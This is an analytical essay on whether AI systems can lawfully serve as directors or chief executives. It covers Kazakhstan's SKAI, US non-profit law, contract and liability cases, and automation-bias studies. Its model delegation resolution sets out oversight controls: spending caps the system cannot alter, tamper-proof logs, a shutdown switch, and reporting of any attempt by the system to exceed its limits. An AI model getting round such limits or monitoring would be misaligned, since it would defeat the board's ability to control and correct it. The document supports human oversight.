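The fund later stopped counting SKAI as an independent director. Ospanov notes that the fund told the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) it had elected SKAI as an independent director. But Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of its later sustainability report, lists eight directors including SKAI and counts only four, all human, as independent. The exchange seems to have adopted the same total, since KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) gives the size of the board as "eight people", which is correct only if SKAI is included.

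The fund's plans for SKAI make independence even harder. Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* describes a wider SKAI "ecosystem" of assistants for procurement, finance, investment, risk management and other work, which the fund intends to combine into one. A board is supposed to check the managers, but if managers used SKAI to prepare a purchasing proposal and SKAI then voted on it, the system would be checking its own work.

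### Is SKAI's appointment lawful?

Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies provides that "a member of the board of directors may only be a natural person". When an association of minority shareholders questioned the appointment, the fund pointed to the special statute that governs it, under which the board consists of a chairperson and members whom the sole shareholder elects. Ospanov finds this reply weak because the special statute establishes who elects the directors but not who is eligible, and ordinary company law still applies where the statute has no rule of its own. If the power to elect overrode the eligibility rule, the government could also appoint a company to the board, which domestic law does not allow.

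Appointing SKAI also raises procedural problems. Directors in Kazakhstan may not delegate their functions, but humans have to upload SKAI's papers and configure its part in the meeting. Ospanov asks who would sign SKAI's ballot when the board votes in absentia, and whether the ballot would count towards the quorum. These questions matter in practice because the board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee vote and five in person. SKAI took part in six meetings, so at least one must have been by absentee vote.

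A court challenge is still unlikely. Kazakh law lets a shareholder contest an unlawful board decision that harms its interests, but the fund's only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI. A director may also sue, but only if they missed the meeting or voted against the decision. The law does not list investors who buy the fund's bonds or enter joint ventures with it among those who may sue. Ospanov advises these investors to seek written assurances, including compensation if a court invalidates a decision because SKAI took part.

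Birchall reports that Kazakhstan's financial regulator considers the appointment a breach of national law. SKAI still kept its seat. HKEXnews' *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a chapter of the 2026 draft listing document for the fund's railway company, describes SKAI as an "additional member on a pilot basis". The pilot label does not obviously affect eligibility, since the company law has no exception for experiments. The case shows that the natural-person rule can achieve little when the only owner wants to break it and outsiders cannot sue.

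On 11 November 2026, Kazakhstan's anti-corruption service detained the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, who had championed SKAI, on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. *Zhenis Kassymbek Takes Helm of Kazakhstan's $88 Billion Samruk-Kazyna State Fund* (Kubaizhanov, 2026) reported the appointment of a successor on 1 December. Two days later, *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (Smolina, 2026) described a new effort to overhaul the fund. The government can end any director's term early, so it could remove SKAI without a court ruling or a change in the law.

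### Should the law allow AI directors?

In *Codifying Command*, an article in the *UC Law Science and Technology Journal*, Kelley (2026) argues that the natural-person rule is increasingly outdated. Kelley would give AI systems full decision-making authority as directors, but only on boards that also include humans. Kelley argues that the AI systems' analysis could improve the board's performance, transparency and oversight of strategy.

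Kelley also identifies three ways to give AI a larger role before the law changes: a power of attorney, a corporate "wrapper" around the system, and bylaws that delegate decisions to it. None would produce an AI director in Delaware. A power of attorney would not let a human director hand over her vote, because Delaware does not let directors vote by proxy. A corporate wrapper would be a legal person but not a natural one, so section 141(b) would still exclude it. Bylaws can assign work to the system, but under section 141(a) only the statute or the certificate of incorporation can transfer the board's own authority. Kelley accepts that present law confines AI to roles without a vote.

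People who sell services to boards disagree about how large a role AI should have on them. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a firm that administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that AI can "call out a director who seems to be deciding against the facts". She added that nobody can hold a bot personally responsible in law. Pippa Begg of Board Intelligence, which makes AI software for boards, expects such systems eventually to interrupt meetings and disagree with directors, but she called giving them a formal vote "a dangerous leap". Mark Freebairn of the search firm Odgers knew of boards that had given a bot a seat and a vote, but said this was very uncommon. He worried that directors would defer to a tool whose conclusions they could not test.

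Most of the benefits that Kelley describes come from the system's analysis, which a board can use without giving the system a vote. Lloyds Banking Group already uses an AI agent to help its directors plan agendas and prepare for meetings. A vote adds something only when it changes the result, which in the example foundation means when Ana and Ben disagree or one of them is absent. It is hard to see why a decision-maker that cannot be sued should decide those votes. Human directors often escape damages for carelessness, as Kelley's side could point out, but they remain liable for disloyalty and bad faith, and they have reputations to lose.

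Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, assumes a different kind of system, with self-awareness, agency and human-like general intelligence. Rhee argues that the law could make such a system a legal person, as it once did with companies, and that letting it manage firms would create more value than using it only as a tool. Rhee's proposal goes further than Kelley's in letting the AI hold office in its own right, but it would limit AI managers to private firms that are not corporations, such as partnerships and LLCs.

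The law already draws a similar line. Corporations must have human directors, but another legal person, such as a company, can manage an LLC or other non-corporate firm. Rhee would keep the line because corporations are generally more consequential and can do more harm to outsiders. Even within private firms, Rhee would require federal registration and reporting, impose capital requirements in return for limited liability, and set rules for removing an AI manager.

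Rhee's reason for excluding corporations does not apply to every non-profit. A $50 million foundation organized as a corporation may affect far fewer people than a large private LLC. If the aim is to limit harm to outsiders, a test based on size or activity would be more precise than one based on legal form.

A better reason to treat non-profits cautiously is that they may have no members. The members of an LLC can agree to an AI manager, bear much of the loss if it performs badly, and write a power to dismiss it into their operating agreement. The example foundation has no members to do any of this, and its directors choose their own successors. If the AI system had a vote, one human director could join with it to fill every vacancy. A rule for removing the system would work only if it gave someone outside the board the power to apply it.

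## Can an AI system act as chief executive?

An AI system can do much of a chief executive's work in an American non-profit, but it cannot hold the office, which is a legal position with duties that only a person can occupy. A board can have software do tasks such as reading applications, choosing suppliers and paying bills, if the directors keep control and humans perform the acts that the law reserves for them.

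### Who may be an officer

State laws are less strict about officers than about directors, who must be human. Section 5732 of Pennsylvania's non-profit law requires every non-profit corporation to have a president, a secretary and a treasurer (Justia, *2023 Pennsylvania Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes*, 2023). The president and secretary must be adult natural persons, but the treasurer may be a corporation.

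The legislature added the exception for treasurers in 1972 because banks sometimes did the job for local charities, according to Nonprofit Issues' *Can accounting firm be nonprofit treasurer?*. The columnist, who has practised for many years, cannot remember seeing a bank do it. The exception covers only corporations, so an accounting firm that is a limited liability partnership does not qualify, and on the same reading neither would an LLC.

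In Pennsylvania, a founder could set up a corporation to serve as treasurer and let its software keep the books. The corporation would still hold the office, and it would need human directors of its own. The state does not let a corporation serve as president.

Changing the job title would not help, because the statute allows other titles for the three posts but still requires "persons who shall act as such". Nonprofit Issues discusses this phrase in a column on whether chief executives count as officers. A foundation that called its software "chief executive" and appointed no president would lack a required officer. If it also appointed a human president, the software's title would have no legal effect.

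Delaware law does not require officers to be natural persons, so a company may be able to serve as an officer. But an AI system is not a legal person, so a resolution appointing one would leave the office vacant.

In Tennessee, Public Chapter 781, which became law in April 2026, excludes artificial intelligence, software, hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Corporations can still be persons under the law. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists companies' experiments with AI chief executives among the sponsors' reasons.

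Other states have considered a direct ban. Ohio's *House Bill 469* would bar AI systems from serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity, and would void any such appointment. The Ohio House of Representatives' page for the bill still listed it in committee in April 2026. A Missouri House bill, the *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, has nearly the same wording. For officers and directors, these bills would mostly confirm existing law. The words "similar role" could extend it, because a court might apply them to a system that makes a chief executive's decisions without holding a title.

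### How a board delegates

A human chief executive gets her authority from the board. The directors pass a resolution and record it in the minutes. The resolution describes what she may do, such as hire staff and sign contracts, and sets limits, perhaps $25,000 for any one contract. She has to report at fixed intervals so the directors can see how she has used her powers. The board can narrow or revoke the delegation at any time, but it should then tell the bank and regular suppliers, who might otherwise keep relying on her signature.

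Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5210* allows the board of a California charity to delegate management to "any person or persons, management company, or committee however composed", provided that the corporation remains under the board's "ultimate direction". Software fits none of these descriptions, because it is neither a person nor a company, and a committee needs people on it.

The board can get much the same practical result by delegating to a person or company that uses an AI system. It could appoint a human president and authorise her to run the grants programme with the system. It could also hire a management company to operate the system under a contract that the foundation could enforce in court. In both cases a legal person receives the authority and answers to the board for what the system does.

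Nonprofit Law Blog's *Delegation & Duty of Care* explains that a Californian board may delegate management but not its responsibility for oversight or its governing function. Adequate oversight includes choosing managers prudently, defining each delegation clearly and adopting procedures to monitor legal compliance and spending. A resolution telling the president to "let the system run the foundation" would, at the least, fail to define the delegation clearly.

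The rules for board committees are more specific. Klimon, in *Beyond the Board*, lists the powers that a non-profit's board typically cannot delegate even to a committee of its own directors:

- authorising distributions
- approving a merger, a sale of all the assets or a dissolution, or recommending one to the members
- appointing people to the board or its committees
- amending the governing documents

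An ordinary grant to an unrelated charity is not a distribution, so the rule does not stop a board from delegating grant decisions. Klimon adds that setting up a committee does not by itself satisfy the directors' fiduciary duties. They still have to supervise the committee, and may rely on it only if they reasonably believe it deserves their confidence. Presumably they would have to supervise software at least as closely as a committee of their colleagues.

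Many states also let a non-profit permanently move powers away from its board. The American Bar Association's 1987 model statute, which about 25 states have adopted, allows the articles of incorporation to give some or all of the board's powers to "a person or persons". The duties attached to those powers then pass from the directors to the recipient. Klimon gives the example of a family foundation in which each branch of the family has its own grant-making body, which is not responsible for what the others do.

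Virginia goes further. The directors of a non-profit without members can agree unanimously to abolish the board and give its powers to another person.

The transfer of duties is an obstacle to installing an AI system by any of these routes. Klimon describes this transfer as a "permanent reassignment of fiduciary responsibility", and software cannot take on that responsibility. A court would therefore have good reason to hold that the powers never left the board. Ordinary delegation avoids this problem because the directors keep their duties.

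### Contracts that software makes

If the example foundation's system negotiates a database subscription with a supplier's system, the foundation is bound even if no human at either organisation sees the terms. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute, covers this case. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

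The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate or respond to transactions "without review or action by an individual". Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. A contract normally requires each party to intend it, and according to the official comments, the decision to program and use the machine supplies that intention.

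Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act. According to the comments, this includes the acts of an electronic agent, which is a "tool" with "no independent volition of its own". Their example is a computer that issues purchase orders when stock runs low. The buyer has made those orders just as if an employee had typed them.

The drafters foresaw that software might one day learn from experience and act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to interpret the definition with such systems in mind. A foundation that regretted a contract might therefore argue that its AI agent was too independent to be a tool. The problem with this argument is that the system is not a legal person, so the supplier would have a contract with nobody.

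The act leaves ordinary contract law in place, including the rules on mistakes. It adds a protection for an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent. If the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can avoid the transaction by reporting the error promptly, returning what she received and taking no benefit from it. A sole trader who typed the wrong price into the foundation's purchasing system might qualify. The foundation could not use this protection for its own system's errors, since it covers only individuals' mistakes. According to the act's comments, any security procedure the parties have agreed on and the general law of mistake govern system errors.

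The act also does not settle what happens when a system exceeds its authority. If the board sets a limit of $2,000 and the system agrees to pay $20,000, a supplier who had no way to know about the limit has a strong claim to payment. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, companies that offer shopping agents deal with this risk through purchase limits, confirmation prompts, logs of the agent's actions, and technical protocols that tell merchants what an agent may do. A limit enforced by the bank or payment software protects the foundation better than one recorded only in the board's minutes.

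### Who answers for the software's mistakes

Software can also cause loss without making a contract. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had booked flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's website chatbot had told Moffatt that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. But according to a page the chatbot linked to, the airline did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund.

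Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

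Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and a loss, so the ruling does not make an organisation liable for every false statement its software produces. The tribunal based the duty on the relationship between a business and its customer. If the example foundation's system told a charity that its grant was certain, and the charity relied on this to hire staff, the charity might struggle to establish the duty because a grant applicant is not obviously a customer. The ruling is also a Canadian small-claims decision, which doesn't bind American courts.

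City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay* reports a Chinese ruling with the opposite result. A chatbot gave a user named Liang false information about university admissions and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost at first instance. The court reasoned that an AI system has no legal capacity, so its output could not be a binding offer.

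Both decisions treat the chatbot as having no legal personality, but they differ on whether its output counted as the company's own. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about fares, and it answered one incorrectly. On the reported facts, nobody had set up the chatbot in Liang's case to offer compensation. A foundation that authorises a system to award grants is closer to Air Canada's position, because it deployed the system to make those awards.

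Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, so that a company answers for its software as it would for a human writer or negotiator. For outsiders, the result is much the same as if the software were treated as a tool. Inside the organisation, however, an employer can sometimes recover its losses from a human agent who exceeded her authority, but it can recover nothing from an AI system. The foundation therefore has to look to the system's supplier, and how much the supplier has agreed to pay depends on the supply contract.

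### Acts that still need a human

An AI system can draft the papers to create a corporation, but a legal person has to be the incorporator. The Pennsylvania regulations in ICNL's *United States of America Pennsylvania Nonprofits Corporations Generally* require incorporators to be corporations or natural persons aged 18 or over. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thought an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, according to Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*.

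An officer or other authorised official must sign tax documents. The IRS's *Form 1023* guidance, which covers a charity's application for tax exemption, requires the signer to tick a box accepting the penalties of perjury and to give a name, a title and the date. The Forum of Regional Associations of Grantmakers' *What You Should Know* (2004) lists who may sign a private foundation's annual return, Form 990-PF: the president, vice president, treasurer, assistant treasurer, chief accounting officer or another authorised corporate officer. The U.S. Code's *Signing of corporation returns* has almost the same list for corporate income tax returns.

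The person who signs the foundation's return declares under penalties of perjury that she has "examined this return" and that, to the best of her knowledge, it is true, correct and complete. Software could fill in the form and even type her name with her permission, but the declaration would still be hers, and it would be false if she had not examined the return.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act does not remove these requirements. Where the law requires an oath or a notary, section 11 allows electronic signatures but keeps the human procedure. In the comments' example, the notary must still be in the room with the signer and confirm her identity.

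Opening a bank account is harder for an AI-run foundation, because the bank asks who is in charge. According to the *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, a bank must identify every individual who owns 25 per cent or more of a corporate customer, and one individual with "significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" it. The bank collects that person's name, date of birth, address and social security or other identification number.

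A non-profit corporation is exempt from the ownership test but not from the control test, according to the FFIEC, a council of American banking regulators. A non-profit with no human manager would therefore have difficulty at the bank, although its lack of owners would not be a problem.

FinCEN expects the control person to be a senior official who is responsible for how the organisation is run and has access to information about its daily operations. A director who attended four meetings a year and left everything else to the software would be a doubtful candidate. In February 2026 FinCEN relaxed the rule so that banks no longer have to repeat the check for every new account, but they must still do it when a customer opens its first account. They must also repeat it if they learn something that casts doubt on the earlier answer, which might include news that an AI system was really in charge.

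### What the example foundation's system may do

In the table, the example foundation is a Delaware corporation with a human president, and its board has approved a delegation like the one at the end of this section. "AI alone" means that no human reviews the decision beforehand, though the foundation remains responsible for it.

| Act | Who may do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Check 2,000 applications against the published criteria and rank them | AI alone | This is preparatory work and commits the foundation to nothing |
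| Award $10,000 to a public charity under an approved programme | AI alone | The president may use the system as a tool within limits the board has set |
| Renew a $1,500 software subscription | AI alone | An electronic agent can form the contract |
| Rebalance the endowment within the board's investment policy | AI alone | The board has already decided the permitted investments and ranges |
| Award $250,000 to a public charity | AI with sign-off | The amount is large enough to need individual attention |
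| Sign a five-year office lease | AI with sign-off | The system could bind the foundation, but a mistake would last for years |
| Produce the minutes of a board meeting | AI with sign-off | Delaware gives this duty to an officer, who can check the system's draft |
| Sign Form 990-PF | Not the AI | An authorised officer must sign under penalties of perjury |
| Open the foundation's first bank account | Not the AI | The bank must identify a human who controls the foundation |
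| Incorporate a subsidiary | Not the AI | The incorporator must be a legal person |
| Fill a vacancy on the board | Not the AI | The directors elect their successors |
| Amend the bylaws, merge or dissolve | Not the AI | These decisions belong to the board |

Of the four acts the system may do alone, making small grants is the least legally certain. The California statute allows delegation to persons, companies and committees, and a critic could argue that a president who never looks at an award has passed her authority to something outside that list. The response is that the awards are still hers, because she chose the criteria, set the limits and can stop the system. That response gets weaker as the grants get larger and she checks them less often.

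The three acts require sign-off more as a precaution than because the law demands it. For example, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act would let the system commit the foundation to the lease. The law does bar the system from some acts, but these are mostly formal or rare and take up little of a chief executive's year. A foundation could follow all these rules and still have software make nearly all its daily decisions. Whether a human's approval of those decisions would be meaningful is a separate question.

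### A model delegation

The spending limits need to cover totals as well as individual grants. With only a $10,000 limit on each grant, a faulty system could approve 200 grants in an afternoon and commit $2 million. A monthly limit of $50,000 reduces the most it could lose between monthly reviews to 0.1 per cent of the endowment. The foundation also has to add together all payments to the same recipient, or the system could split one $50,000 grant into five of $10,000.

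The resolution below names Ana, one of the foundation's directors, as president. It gives the authority to her rather than to the software, so it complies with both the California and Delaware rules.

1. The board appoints Ana as president. She manages the foundation's daily work under the board's ultimate direction and may use the AI system to do it. The system holds no office and has no vote.
2. The system may award grants of up to $10,000 each to public charities, under programmes that the board has approved, and no more than $50,000 in any month. It may spend up to $2,000 on any one purchase within the budget. It may rebalance investments within the board's policy. All payments to one recipient within twelve months count as a single payment.
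3. The foundation's bank must block any payment above these limits unless Ana has approved it. The system cannot change the limits or its own access to the accounts.
4. Ana must approve larger grants and purchases, all leases, and any decision to hire or dismiss staff. Grants above $100,000 also need a vote of the board.
5. Only the board may elect directors, change the governing documents, approve a merger or dissolution, change the grant criteria or investment policy, or approve a payment to a director, an officer or the system's supplier.
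6. Ana signs tax returns and other sworn documents after reading them. She is the person whom the foundation names to its bank as being in control.
7. The system must record every decision, the information it used, the criterion it applied and the version of the software. The foundation keeps these records where neither the system nor its supplier can alter them.
8. Each month Ana checks a random sample of awards and refusals. She reports the results to the board, with total spending, complaints and any attempt by the system to exceed its limits.
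9. Ana or any director may switch the system off at any time without giving a reason. Whoever does so tells the bank to cancel the system's access to the accounts. Only the board may switch it on again.
10. The foundation keeps enough staff and records to work for 30 days without the system.
11. This delegation ends after one year unless the board renews it. It also stops if the supplier replaces the underlying model, until Ana has tested the new one and the board has approved it.

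## When do human directors become a rubber stamp?

Directors become a rubber stamp when they approve a system's decisions without examining them, and they can do so without breaking any formal rule. Suppose the example foundation adopts a careful delegation, with spending limits, a human president and a board vote on every grant above $100,000. Each quarter, its AI system sends the three directors a list of recommended grants, with a paragraph of reasons for each. The directors meet, approve the whole list in ten minutes and record the vote. Ana, the president, signs the necessary documents. The system has chosen the grants, even though humans hold every office and cast every vote.

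### Twenty-two seconds per application

A board that meets four times a year for three hours has 12 hours in total. If it reviewed 2,000 applications and discussed nothing else, it would have about 22 seconds for each. Spending ten minutes reading each application would take 333 hours. If three directors split the work, each would spend 111 hours on it, nearly three working weeks, and only one director would read each application.

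Directors of a foundation with human staff don't have time to read every application either, and nobody expects them to. But a programme officer has read each one, and the directors can ask her why she turned one down. If software replaces the programme staff, the directors may be the only people left who could notice a mistake, and they have no more time than before.

### What courts expect of directors

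The best-known American case on inattentive charity directors concerns Sibley Memorial Hospital, a non-profit in Washington, D.C. Patients sued several of its directors, whom the hospital called trustees, over the management of its money. In *Stern v. Lucy Webb Hayes National Training School for Deaconesses & Missionaries* (1974), Judge Gesell found that two officers, the administrator and the treasurer, had run the hospital almost alone from the early 1950s until the administrator died in 1968. The 1960 bylaws provided for a finance committee and an investment committee, but neither met until 1971.

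The treasurer, Mr Ernst, left much of the hospital's money in accounts that paid little or no interest. In 1971 more than a third of the nearly $4 million available for investment was in checking accounts. Most of the money was with institutions where Sibley trustees also held posts. The trustees testified that they routinely approved Ernst's recommendations and rarely read the audits critically. Several said he regarded their suggestions as "interference", and none of them pressed the point.

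Gesell rejected the claim that the trustees had conspired to enrich the banks, but held that all five on trial had breached their duty to supervise. Directors may delegate investment decisions if they check the delegate's work from time to time. They may rely on an expert as "a tool for interpreting the delegate's reports", but they must still read the reports. A director who lets someone else's mismanagement go unchecked commits a separate wrong.

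Gesell imposed a mild remedy, with no damages and no removals. He noted that the whole board shared the blame, no trustee had profited personally and the hospital had already corrected many of the practices. His order required the hospital to have a written investment policy, review its investments regularly and disclose the trustees' ties to financial institutions. For five years, the treasurer had to report all business with connected institutions before each board meeting. Every new trustee had to read the opinion.

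Most of these facts could recur with an AI system in Ernst's place. But Ernst refused to answer questions, which might have alerted a careful trustee. An AI system would probably answer any question immediately and fluently, and its answer may not describe how it reached its decision.

In *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), a Delaware court held that directors' duty to supervise requires them to try in good faith to ensure that the board receives adequate reports on the corporation's legal compliance and performance. The case concerned a health-care company that faced criminal charges and huge liabilities over payments to doctors and other providers. Directors are liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, and the court called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. It found the claims against Caremark's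 directors extremely weak and approved a settlement that required little of them.

The *Caremark* opinion also explains why directors are rarely held liable for bad decisions. Even if a judge thinks a decision "stupid", the directors are not liable if they followed a rational process or tried in good faith to serve the corporation. This protects a thoughtful board that makes poor grants more than a board that rubber-stamps good ones, because rubber-stamping is a flaw in the process.

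Caremark was a business, but the same section of Delaware's statute governs a nonstock corporation's board by default, so a court would probably apply the duty to the example foundation. How the duty would apply to AI is uncertain. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a *Caremark* claim about the oversight of AI (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, 2026). According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), directors who use AI for monitoring must make a good-faith effort to validate and supervise the model, but need not understand its inner workings. Mojica (2026), in *AI In The C-Suite*, imagines that Caremark's board had used an AI system that caught only 40 per cent of illegal payments. The directors might still have escaped liability, because they had a monitoring system, even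 though it worked poorly.

A board can also fail by giving its authority away, which lawyers call abdication. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), the chief executive of DSC Communications had a contract that put him in charge of general management and let him leave with up to $20 million if he judged in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably. A stockholder argued that the threat of this payment would stop the directors from doing their job. Delaware's Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that an informed decision to delegate is itself a business judgment and that DSC's board remained free to overrule its chief executive if it was willing to pay.

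The lower court had assumed that a contract could amount to abdication if it prevented a board from acting in practice, but thought $20 million was too little to have that effect at a company of DSC's size. The same sum would be 40 per cent of the example foundation's endowment. If the AI supplier's contract charged a cancellation fee that large, the directors could hardly claim to be free to cancel. They might be almost as dependent on the supplier if they had dismissed everyone who knew how to process applications.

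Most rubber-stamping is not abdication in this sense, because the directors can still switch the system off whenever they like and so have kept their authority. They are at fault, as the Sibley trustees were, for not using it.

### May directors rely on an AI system?

Directors cannot check everything, so statutes protect them when they rely on other people. Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the corporation's records, or on information and opinions from its officers, employees and board committees. It also covers reliance on any other person the corporation selected with reasonable care, on matters the director reasonably believes are within that person's expertise.

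An AI system is not an officer, an employee or a committee, and Mojica argues that it is not an expert either, because it cannot bear responsibility. All the cases on the statute so far have involved information that humans gathered and produced. A director's best argument for relying on an AI system's output is probably that it counts as "records", which the statute does not require a person to have made. A payment ledger kept by software looks like a corporate record, but a ranking of grant applicants looks more like an opinion, and the statute protects reliance on opinions only when they come from the people it lists.

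California's similar list for business corporations includes "other persons" with expert competence. National Law Review's *Does The Business Judgement Rule Protect Decisions Based On AI?* (2023) suggested that an AI system might qualify because the state's Corporations Code defines "person" so poorly. Directors should not depend on that argument, since an AI system is not a legal person.

A safer course is to rely on a human who has checked the system. A commentary on Mondaq argues that directors' protection has to come through the people who use and validate the AI, not through its output. In the example foundation, the directors could rely on Ana's report about the grants if she has tested the system and examined a sample of its decisions. If she forwards its recommendations unread, the directors are relying on a check she has not made.

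In *Directors' Duties in the AI Era*, Andrew Bell, the chief justice of New South Wales, finds the same difficulty in Australian law (Bell 2026). He explains that directors may delegate their powers to an employee or any other "person", which excludes AI systems. They may rely on expert advice only after making an "independent assessment" of it, and Bell asks how a director could assess advice when nobody can know the data or reasoning behind it. Under the business judgment rule, courts normally don't second-guess directors' honest and informed decisions. Bell thinks it "extremely doubtful" that the rule would protect a director who simply adopts an AI system's recommendation.

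In a related argument, Montagnani and Passador (2026) say that courts defer to directors because they assume directors have exercised judgment. That assumption becomes harder to make when directors neither understand nor seriously question the system that shaped a decision.

None of this forbids directors from using AI. In *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), the first Australian judgment to consider directors' use of AI, the court saw "nothing objectionable" in tools that help with board papers, according to the Institute of Directors' *AI in the boardroom* (2026). It also held that directors owe their duties of care personally and cannot delegate them. Some scholars Bell discusses go further and expect courts to ask whether a board used all the AI tools that could have informed it. Bell thinks this may demand too much. If courts adopted that test, directors could be at fault for ignoring an AI system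 as well as for obeying it.

A director who falls outside a reliance statute is liable only if someone proves a breach of duty, and a Delaware foundation's certificate can excuse its directors from damages for carelessness. A court would most likely order honest but idle directors to do better, much as the court did in *Stern*.

### How well people check automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong, or to miss problems that the automation does not flag. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested it on a task somewhat like reviewing applications. The researchers asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some of them. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong,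 depending on the group. Four of the last seven were wrong, and only those seven counted toward the score.

Participants judged 66 to 68 per cent of those seven figures correctly. Accepting every figure would have scored three out of seven, or 43 per cent, so human review helped. But the reviewers still misjudged about a third of the figures, even though the rules were clear and the source table was on the screen. Seeing three wrong figures at the start did not make them better at catching later ones. When they had to correct each figure they rejected, they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that participants with more favourable attitudes to AI were less likely to correct its mistakes.

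Whether such reviewers help depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose they misjudge a third of the right answers and a third of the wrong ones. They would cut the error rate to 33 per cent for a system that is wrong 57 per cent of the time, as in this experiment, but raise it to 33 per cent for one that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, if they could overrule it freely. Real reviewers might overrule a good system less often, but the calculation shows why adding a human does not always improve decisions.

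Experts make these mistakes too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI system's estimate. Across 560 assessments, they changed their minds 67 times about whether the share was above 25 per cent. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, which is a bad sign for a board with 22 seconds per application.

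People also reject good advice from AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Participants made an identification, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. The public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9 per cent of trials, and the cadets did so less often.

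In the tumour and West Point experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the system's. Directors who receive a finished list have no earlier answer to defend. The task may also matter, because choosing between grant applicants is more like hiring than counting cells. *BiasLab* (2026) describes a hiring study in which people without AI advice chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When a racially biased AI system made recommendations, participants picked its favoured candidates up to 90 per cent of the time.

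Automation bias seems to be weaker when reviewers know the field and care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts working on tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. An experiment on parole decisions, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), suggests that a system's explanations can also help. The example foundation's directors should therefore do better than online workers if they know the field and care about the result, but only on applications they have time to read.

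### Green's case against human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and, drawing on earlier research, argued that people generally cannot do the checking these policies expect of them. Green also argued that the policies legitimise faulty systems. An agency can point to its human reviewer instead of showing that the algorithm works, and both the agency and its supplier can avoid blame when it fails.

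Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have to review and approve both before the agency could adopt the system.

The argument applies fairly well to foundations. Three respectable directors may reassure donors that someone is checking the grants when nobody is. A defender of human oversight could reply that Green's evidence reflects badly designed review, and the better results with experts give that reply some support. But Green's practical demand still stands, because a foundation that believes its directors can catch the system's mistakes can test whether they do.

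A better defence of human directors is that they do more than catch errors. Even a director who is bad at spotting mistakes can stop the system, explain a refusal to an applicant and answer to a court. Software cannot take legal responsibility in her place. This is a good reason to keep humans on the board, but it does not entitle the foundation to tell donors that a human has examined every grant.

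### What boards do now

Many boards already use AI, mostly to prepare for meetings. Birchall reports that in a survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, 49 per cent of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions humans should continue to make as AI improves. The figure doesn't show what boards have decided, and Board Intelligence, the software company that ran the survey, sells AI to boards.

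Board Intelligence also built the agent that helps Lloyds Banking Group's directors prepare for meetings. Lloyds announced it in April 2026, and Birchall calls the bank the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, to acknowledge using such an agent. According to press reports that Bell cites, the agent may also review confidential material, check decisions for bias and assess the performance of executives and employees. If directors relied on it to assess executives, they would be using software to judge the managers they are supposed to supervise.

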